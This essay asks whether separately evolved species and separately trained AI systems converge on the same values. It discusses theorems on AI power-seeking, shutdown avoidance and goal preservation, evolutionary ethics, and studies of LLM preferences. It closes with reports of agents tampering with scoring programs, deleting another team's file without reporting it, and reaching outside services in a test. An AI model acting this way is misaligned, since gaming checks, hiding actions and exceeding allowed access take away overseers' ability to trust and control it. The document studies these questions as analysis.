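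Shutdown resembles the left door, because an agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Not getting caught is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual scoring. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, in the real world, agents that plan far ahead would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

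The proof applies only to agents that always find the best course of action in a finite world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would take power away from others. They also found an environment where most goals are better achieved without seeking power. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit enormously can raise the average even if most do better with another route.

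### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's desires, but considers a wider range of decisions. The agent may care about anything that distinguishes one possible course of history from another, including which action it took. If it makes a single choice between two actions and nothing depends on its later decisions, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This is true even if one action is seizing a power station and the other is doing nothing.

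Gallow does find three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that leads to one certain outcome can turn out to be wonderful or terrible, depending on the agent's desires. A gamble averages several outcomes, so its value is usually less extreme. If the values of outcomes follow the same bell curve, the spread of an action's value is proportional to

√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

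where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome but about 0.71 for an even gamble between two. With three or more actions, the one with the widest spread is the most likely to come out on top. The effect can be slight. In one illustration the agent's chances of choosing three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

The agent is also biased towards keeping its options open. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait on the first day nine times in ten. The reasoning is the same as in the two-door argument, so Gallow and Turner agree about the simple case.

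Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and another choice if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing can lead to many further choices and its desires are no more likely to count against death than against anything else. So an agent can want more options without wanting to survive. It can also want them without wanting to get rid of people, since a world with other decision-makers may give it more choices than an empty one.

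The third bias is towards keeping one's desires. An agent that keeps its present desires can later choose whichever of two outcomes it likes better. If it changes them, its future self will pick one particular outcome, whether or not the present self would have wanted it. This choice has the same structure as the one between the two doors. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 percent likely to keep its desires. If the values of the possible histories are all drawn from the same distribution, the probability is again two in three.

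In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler question whether rational agents need to protect their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because once the goal is gone, nothing requires the agent to serve it. This seems right for an agent whose goals drift. It is less convincing when the agent changes its goal through an action, such as installing new software, because it chooses that action while it still has the old goal and can foresee that the change will make that goal harder to achieve.

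According to Gallow, none of these biases shows that disaster is the likely result of building a superintelligence. An outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either.

### When more power is better for everyone

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. "Wider" can be defined in several ways, and the definitions support different predictions about an agent whose utilities we know nothing about.

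| How the larger set of lotteries compares with the smaller | Which set the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| It includes everything in the smaller set and more | The larger, more than half the time |
| It extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | The larger, almost certainly |
| It includes a copy of the smaller set with some outcomes swapped, and more | The larger, at least half the time |

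The middle row is the strongest result, and it doesn't depend on counting goals. It applies to all-purpose resources such as energy or money, if they make an agent more effective at whatever it tries to do. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would then want more of these resources, and would accept a small enough risk to get them.

The bottom row is weaker because extra options may be useless. Suppose there are two paths, and outcome 3 has probability 1/6 whatever the agent chooses. The first path gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2 and outcome 2 with probability 1/3. The second path offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives outcome 1 with probability 1/3 and outcome 2 with probability 1/2, and the other gives outcome 1 with probability 1/6 and outcome 2 with probability 2/3. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first path, and an agent with the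 opposite preference will take the second. If both preferences are equally likely, the agent is equally likely to take either path, even though the second offers an additional lottery.

Most real decisions close off some possibilities and open others, so none of these comparisons applies exactly. Tarsney proves that no convergent subgoal can rank all the options an agent might face. The prediction is more useful for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power. If it could bring about any outcome for certain, it could also bring about any lottery over outcomes, so no other position could give it more options. An ordinary agent choosing between, say, more money and more free time is much harder to predict.

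### Which goals do we count?

The two-door argument also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would mean we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

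A clever agent would plausibly see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. If so, its rewards for those states are not independent, and the number of states tells us very little about what it will do. Shutdown may look unattractive in the theorem partly because we chose to describe it as one state and everything else as many.

The count also treats every rearrangement of an agent's rewards as equally likely. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime. This doesn't make the person more likely to commit one, because their values came from upbringing and experience rather than random shuffling.

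Suppose the designers of an AI system want it to take the left door, and training gives it exactly the goal they intended 95 percent of the time and a random goal the other 5 percent. Since two thirds of random goals favor the right door, the system will choose that door in about 3.3 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent if its goals were always random. Both figures come from the same theorem, but the difference between them depends on how the agent got its goals, which the theorem doesn't cover. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they warn that this may be hard.

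The goals of real agents may favour survival more than randomly drawn goals would. A lineage of agents like Gallow's roulette player, who soon dies, would leave few descendants. Any evolved agent comes from a long line of ancestors that lived long enough to reproduce, so we can expect evolved aliens to avoid most dangers even if minds with random goals would not. Commercial competition could have a similar effect on machines, if customers keep the ones that are hard to break and replace the rest. This argument relies on selection, which would operate on any planet with life, rather than on a count of possible goals. But selection favours whatever helped in the past, which is often a limited appetite for food, territory or risk, so it gives much less reason to expect an agent that wants as much power as it can get.

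## Drives and moral norms in evolved species

Animals avoid danger because they fear things like heights and hate pain, not because they have worked out that survival helps them reach their other goals. Natural selection has made them want many useful things, and dread many harmful ones, for their own sake. Aliens that evolved would also have wants and fears of this kind, but theirs might differ from ours.

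### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

We can infer little about what a species wants from the fact that it is intelligent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

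The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common. Evolved goals aren't random, so Bostrom expects an evolved alien to be easier to predict than an artificial mind. It would probably have motives related to food, temperature, injury, disease, predators and offspring. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation.

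These are categories of motive, and what satisfies them can differ a great deal. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought the woman was inherently attractive to any observer. A giant alien insect may well have sexual desires, but presumably for other giant insects.

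### The conscience of a hive-bee

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathize with them and help them. As its memory improves, it keeps recalling and comparing its past actions. Suppose it once took food from a companion. Hunger is intense but brief, and hard to recall vividly after a meal, but the social instinct is always present. The animal therefore remembers the theft without the hunger that prompted it, and feels dissatisfied. Once the species has language, the group can express how members ought to behave, and habit strengthens each member's obedience.

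Darwin did not expect every conscience to approve of the same things. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied in a later edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Most people now condemn infanticide, but this seems to support Sidgwick only weakly, because we also have contraception and more food, and a bee without them might decide differently.

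Darwin's word "inevitably" is also too strong. His argument depends on the social instinct outlasting the desires that compete with it. In a species with a permanent desire for dominance and only brief moments of sympathy, the same process would make individuals regret their kindness.

### What natural selection rules out

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street uses the dependence of values on evolution to challenge a whole family of theories about morality. She lists six judgements that people in most cultures accept, including that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. She then reverses each one. A creature that saw danger as a reason to do something, and kinship as a reason to harm someone, would run off cliffs and attack its own young,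 and so would leave few descendants.

Street compares human values with reversed ones to show how much natural selection has influenced ours. The comparison also supports convergence, because the reversed values would be disastrous on any planet where animals can die and have to reproduce.

But selection leaves many other possibilities. In Street's example, if we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing offspring that were not their own, and females would not hold it against them and would soon accept them as mates. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and value our own survival only when it was useful to others. Lions and social insects both reproduce successfully by behaving in these ways.

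Street argues that we inherit unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than finished moral opinions. These tendencies influence the judgements we reach through language, culture and reflection. If they had been different, our considered judgements would probably have differed too.

Street argues against moral realism, the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our attitudes. Realists have to explain how these truths relate to the evolution of our values. If there is no relation, our values could be mostly correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

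Realists could reply that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they recognized moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who feel they must protect their children leave more descendants, whether or not it is independently true that they should. The feeling links a circumstance to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, note that other philosophers object to arguments like Street's because the same reasoning would undermine many of our other beliefs.

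If evolution tends to produce minds that recognize moral truths, separate civilizations should converge on those truths, whereas if Street is right, their values should match only where the same responses help them reproduce. The example of lions can't show which explanation is correct, because a realist can say that lions never evolved the ability to make moral judgements.

### Would aliens be kind?

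In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who write about the risks of advanced AI, say that even a list of what 90 percent of spacefaring species have in common might be short. They find it possible that human and alien values hardly overlap, and also quite plausible that they overlap a lot. They expect more overlap with evolved aliens than with misaligned AI systems, because evolution would have shaped the aliens' values as it shaped ours. They tentatively guess that many species would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly.

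Their reasoning is that wide concern for others depends on a particular combination of circumstances:

- **Sociality.** Individuals need the help of others outside their own family.
- **Limited intelligence.** They can't calculate exactly how much each act of kindness will benefit them, so a general feeling of goodwill does the job instead.
- **Speed.** The species develops too fast for natural selection to narrow that goodwill again.

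A species that was better at calculating, or that spent longer at this stage, might care only about those who could repay it.

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* is about AI, but much of its argument also applies to biology. Kindness probably helped our ancestors form alliances and trust each other, but other species could get these benefits from a reputation for honesty, or from minds that others can easily read. Even a species that came to care about its partners' goals would differ from ours in the details, such as how much it cared, how patient it was and which kinds of cheating it noticed.

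Soares also suspects that human empathy depends on a quirk of our brains. We seem to understand other people with the same machinery we use to understand ourselves, so imagining someone else's pain can be painful. A species that used separate machinery might understand others' suffering without being bothered by it.

This point is more convincing for AI than for aliens. Soares grants that reusing the machinery is an obvious shortcut when an individual and its companions have similar minds. Members of almost any social species would have similar minds, so empathy within a species may be fairly common. This gives less reason to expect aliens to feel empathy towards us.

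Darwin collected a few reports of what looks like sympathy in birds, which are only distant relatives of ours. A traveller in Utah found a blind pelican that was very fat, presumably because its companions had been feeding it. Another informant saw Indian crows feeding two or three blind companions. If biologists confirmed that birds do this out of sympathy, it would suggest that sympathy can arise separately in different lineages. But these are anecdotes, and Darwin also knew of herds that drive out or gore their wounded members.

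### Why cooperation can pay without kindness

The case for convergence is stronger for rules that benefit even selfish agents. Game theorists study these rules with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders each promise to deliver goods. Each can cooperate by delivering them or cheat by keeping them. The table shows the first trader's payoffs, and the second trader's follow the same pattern.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader cheats |
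|---|---|---|
| **First trader cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **First trader cheats** | 5 | 1 |

If two agents meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* that they will trade again. The second trader uses a strategy of permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the first trader cheats and then cheating forever. If the first trader always cooperates, the expected total is

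3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

If the first trader cheats immediately, the gain is 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before cheating doesn't help, because the trader would face the same comparison then.

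| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If cheating a cooperative partner earned 9 instead of 5, the chance of another round would have to be at least 3/4. But the points could represent anything, such as food, money or grains of sand, and neither trader has to like the other. The result therefore applies to any species whose members deal with each other repeatedly, can recognize and remember a cheat, and lose something when a partner stops cooperating.

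Permanent retaliation against cheats can sustain cooperation between traders, but it doesn't guarantee that cooperation will begin. If both traders always cheat, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so that arrangement is stable too. Permanent retaliation is also fragile, because a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. A species that often made mistakes would need to forgive some of them. We can expect successful social species to have ways of dealing with cheats, but we can't expect them all to use the same ones.

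Rules like these can also become final goals. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if others can't trust its promises. It could solve this by coming to value keeping its word as an end in itself, if others can verify the change. Natural selection might have a similar effect if individuals could recognize sincere partners and preferred to deal with them.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

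Human societies seem to agree about cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They found 962, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Even this looks like a conflict between two of the seven behaviours, in which bravery outweighed respect for property.

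The last column of the table suggests what another species would need in order to have a similar rule.

| Behaviour | Problem it helps with | What another species would need |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Spreading genes that relatives share | A way to recognize relatives or stay near them |
| Helping one's group | Tasks that are easier together | Work that benefits from numbers |
| Returning favours | Exchange over time | Repeated dealings and a good memory |
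| Being brave | Contests over resources | Rivals who judge each other's strength |
| Deferring to superiors | Avoiding costly fights | Lasting differences in power |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | Bargaining | Resources that can be shared |
| Respecting earlier possession | Disputes over ownership | Things that an individual can hold or defend |

None of these conditions requires a human body, and several are probably common. But a species with no lasting differences in power would have little use for deference, and one that never met its relatives would have no chance to help them.

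The result is less surprising than it first appears because Curry and colleagues looked for judgements about cooperation. Their count doesn't measure how much of morality concerns other things, such as forbidden foods or the proper treatment of the dead. They also didn't find evidence of all seven rules in every society. When a description never mentions a rule, we can't tell whether people there lacked it or the anthropologist didn't record it.

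The 60 societies are also much less independent than 60 civilizations would be. Taking one society from each of 60 cultural regions limits the effect of borrowing between neighbours, but all of the people belong to one species. They have similar brains, raise helpless children, live in groups and inherited many of their social feelings from the same ancestors. Like the *Anolis* lizards on separate islands, they started with nearly the same biology. The study is good evidence that these rules hold across very different human cultures, but only weak evidence that they would hold in species with a different biology, where we have to rely mostly on the mathematics.

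### Who benefits, and what they enjoy

The mathematics does not determine whom a rule protects. Suppose the second trader is too weak to retaliate and has to keep delivering even when cheated. The first trader then gets 5 in every round by cheating and 3 by cooperating, so cheating is better however likely they are to meet again. Cattle are in roughly this position with humans. A civilization could be honest among equals and have no regard for anyone weaker, including us.

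Family loyalty can vary in the same way. Biologists expect a gene for helping relatives to spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related. This inequality should hold wherever there is heredity and natural selection, but *r* depends on how a species reproduces. Human brothers and sisters have an *r* of 1/2, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. In bees, males develop from unfertilized eggs. A female therefore has an *r* of 3/4 with a full sister but only 1/4 with a brother, so the benefit to a brother has to be more than four times the cost. (Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers in a real hive are half-sisters.) In a species that reproduced by cloning, *r* would be 1, and individuals might sacrifice themselves for a clone as readily as we would give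 up a finger to save a hand.

Darwin's bees therefore follow the same principle as we do, but in bees it favours different relatives. Darwin also noticed that the sympathy of social animals extends only to members of their own group. Many people now care about strangers, and even about other species, but this may depend on the unusual history that Soares and Bensinger describe.

Species may vary even more in what they enjoy for its own sake. Honest trade is useful to a species whether it loves music or polished stones. Selection limits what animals enjoy, since those that disliked nourishing food would starve, but it has much less control over enjoyments that take little time or energy and have no single useful object. Darwin observed that various animals have some sense of beauty but admire widely different things, and he expected the moral sense to vary in the same way. Soares and Bensinger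 think many advanced species may feel nothing at all. They put the odds at two or three to one against consciousness being widespread among such species, but allow a one in four chance that their thinking about this contains a huge mistake. A species without feelings would still have goals but would not enjoy achieving them.

### Could reflection bring them together?

Civilizations that start with different values might still end up with the same ones if they thought carefully enough. Moral realism is the most direct reason to expect this. If there are moral truths, good thinkers on any planet might discover them, as they would discover arithmetic.

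For this to happen, the thinkers would need some way to detect their moral errors. A merchant who counts badly loses money, and so has a reason to learn to count properly. If Street is right, nothing comparable corrects moral errors, because a species with false moral beliefs can flourish as long as those beliefs help it raise its young.

The thinkers would also have to act on what they found. Bostrom argues that even if moral facts exist, and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be extremely intelligent and still be unable to understand them. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at planning.

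A weaker argument for convergence does not assume that moral facts exist. When people reflect on their values, they often change them for reasons their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and people from different backgrounds can persuade one another. If reflection everywhere involves checking for inconsistencies and considering other points of view, it might lead other species in similar directions. But our evidence comes from humans, who begin with many of the same values and want to agree with those around them, so their agreement may come from these shared traits rather than from reflection.

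Street also doubts that reflection can free us from the values we started with, because we can examine any of our values only by relying on others. A bee that asked whether it should kill its brothers would judge partly by its devotion to the hive.

Some values can't be derived from shared methods. If one species cared most about building reefs and another about polishing stones, each could work out that theft interferes with its projects, and both might adopt similar laws against it. But no amount of reasoning about theft would give the reef-builders a reason to value polished stones for their own sake.

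Even species that began with the same feelings might resolve the inconsistencies in those feelings differently. Most people feel a strong urge to rescue a child drowning in front of them, and a much weaker one to help a child far away. They can remove the inconsistency by caring more about the distant child or less about the near one. Soares uses a similar case to argue that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up valuing.

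Practical needs might still push reflective species towards impartial rules. A law that openly favours one party is hard to justify to the others, so large groups of roughly equal individuals have a reason to prefer laws that treat members alike. That reason applies only to those whose agreement matters. A species would probably extend its concern to powerless outsiders only if it already cared about them a little.

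## Goals and values in separately trained AI systems

Companies keep training new language models, and researchers can put the same questions to all of them to see which values recur. We can't rerun the evolution of a social species to make the same comparison. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, its developers turn it into an assistant, first by giving it example answers to imitate and then by rewarding good answers. If capable minds tend towards the same goals, models from rival companies should have increasingly similar preferences as they become more capable.

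### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this trend in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including the gift of a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

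A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* 84 percent of the time. A program finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If they also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences fit on a single scale.

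Larger models fitted a single scale better and had fewer circular preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

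*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the held-back choices on average. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model can rank outcomes consistently without working to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

### Why more capable models agree more

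To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's list of utilities as an arrow in a space with one dimension per outcome. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

similarity = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²) ).

The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose one model's utilities for less poverty, a kayak and an asteroid impact are 2, 0 and −2, and another's are 1, 1 and −2. The similarity is 6/(√8 × √6), or about 0.87.

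Models' utilities were substantially more similar at higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the trend held across model families. Utilities also varied less among models with similar scores when those scores were higher.

Some of this trend may only reflect less noisy answers. Two models with the same underlying preferences would still give different answers if each added its own random noise. If the noise had the same variance as the preferences, their expected similarity would be about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the variance of the noise fell to a ninth of that, the similarity would rise to 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, even though the underlying preferences hadn't changed. The decline in circular preferences suggests that small models' answers are noisier. Extreme outcomes also have a large effect on this measure. In the example above, the two models disagree about the kayak, but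 their similarity stays high because both dislike asteroids.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models agree mainly because their pretraining data overlaps. Similar post-training could also contribute, since all the models they tested were chat assistants. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) studied when sameness appears in the content of answers, not in values. It found that a model's answers to the same prompt were already close to paraphrases of each other after the imitation stage, before any training with rewards. The paper leaves open whether imitation creates this sameness or exposes patterns from pretraining.

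Models trained on much of the same text resemble the *Anolis* lizards that evolved similarly on separate islands from nearly the same starting point. The similarity of the models' values is therefore weak evidence about the machines of a civilization that trained them on other writing. But it suggests that values depend heavily on data, since rival companies that share sources did not produce models whose preferences varied at random. If so, an alien company's models would probably get their values from alien data.

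Mazeika and colleagues also found that preferences can change a great deal while capability stays the same. They had a language model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions with answers from a simulated citizens' assembly, which is very little data compared with what a model reads in pretraining. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

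### Do other tests find the same values?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified, such as security, tradition and achievement. The models clustered at the edge of the human range. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later generations gave more concentrated answers than earlier ones.

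Post-training shifted Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but it shifted early Llama models in a direction well away from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's final values depend on the developer's training recipe and not only on its size.

"Concentrated" means that one model's answers vary little, not that different models agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a small spread but is 1.505 units from the human average, while Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 units away. Newer models can also vary more than older ones. In the main comparison, the spread is 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

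*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material. The researchers collected questions that people had asked chatbots, online forums and an advice column, and generated several replies to each. Hundreds of people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers kept the replies whose ratings correlated with people's scores for one of the values, then asked 44 models to rate them in the same way. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and scored low on power, achievement and tradition.

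Larger models in this study gave some values much higher scores than others, while small models scored all ten about the same. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because two large models can share the same strong preferences.

The two studies disagree about which values the models share, although both use Schwartz's list of values. Zhang and colleagues found that stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, ranked first in nine of their 12 leading closed models. Security was not among the top three values of any model in their main comparison, but Han and colleagues found it to be one of the three values that most models favour.

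A third method gives a different ranking. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models tended to choose exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Different models therefore tend to agree when given the same test, but the values they appear to share depend on the test. They may have learned similar ways of interpreting questions more than a fixed set of goals.

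Even a single model can seem to have different values when it answers in different formats. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models everyday moral dilemmas. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions, and separately from the order of its arguments in a long answer. The two sets of values were weakly correlated, and post-training improved the match only modestly.

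### What a forced choice can hide

The most widely quoted result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics have focused on the paper's rule that a model must answer "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o valued all the lives equally on the scale with a neutral midpoint, but a ranking of countries appeared on the scale without one.

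*Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models two extra answers, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. "Depends" may reflect the gaps in preferences that Thornley describes, which differ from indifference. A test that accepts only two answers can't detect such gaps, so it tends to make preferences look complete.

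The setting matters too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested models in five deployment contexts and found that the context changed how they ranked countries.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They repeated their questions in seven languages, with altered punctuation, new phrasings and different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. They also noticed that a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Averaging over both orders produces an even split, which the method records as indifference, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate. They add that a model may deny favouring one nationality when asked directly, even though its choices across many questions show a pattern of doing so.

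These replies make it unlikely that the rankings are just noise, but they don't show that the rankings would influence a model that was free to treat people equally. A slight leaning that appears only under a forced choice could be a stable trait without being a goal. Two models that share only such leanings, picked up from the same text, would have much less in common than two agents that pursue the same goals.

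### How often agents cheat

Behaviour is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

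The table shows the average share of runs that involved cheating across 25 scenarios. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
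| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models can carry out long tasks on a computer, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so being capable enough to work as an agent doesn't determine how a model behaves. Sharing a developer doesn't determine it either, since Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

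Differences in capability could still explain part of the spread. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's lighter, cheaper line, and a model that can't do a task properly may be more likely to take a shortcut. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare models that are equally good at the tasks when cheating is impossible.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models cheated in its tests of hacking skills without being prompted to. It counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task as cheating, and it warns that its automated monitor may have missed some cases. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, all five models cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. One model kept trying to solve a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and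 ended up running code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems.

Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in that test, while OpenAI's had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the results don't conflict, but they are a reason not to treat a low rate as a fixed trait of one company's systems. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on training methods and not only on capability.

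Separately trained AI systems may be more alike in having an incentive to cheat than in how often they cheat. Any developer who rewards a measured score will sometimes reward an agent for raising the score without doing the work. Alien developers who trained machines this way would face the same problem, whatever the machines were for. How often their machines cheated would depend on how carefully the developers designed the rewards and what else they did in training.

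### The coin at the end of the level

Even a reward that an agent cannot exploit may not determine which goal the agent learns. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

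The goals "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so other details of training, such as which goal was easier for the network to learn, must have determined which one the agents learned. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often.

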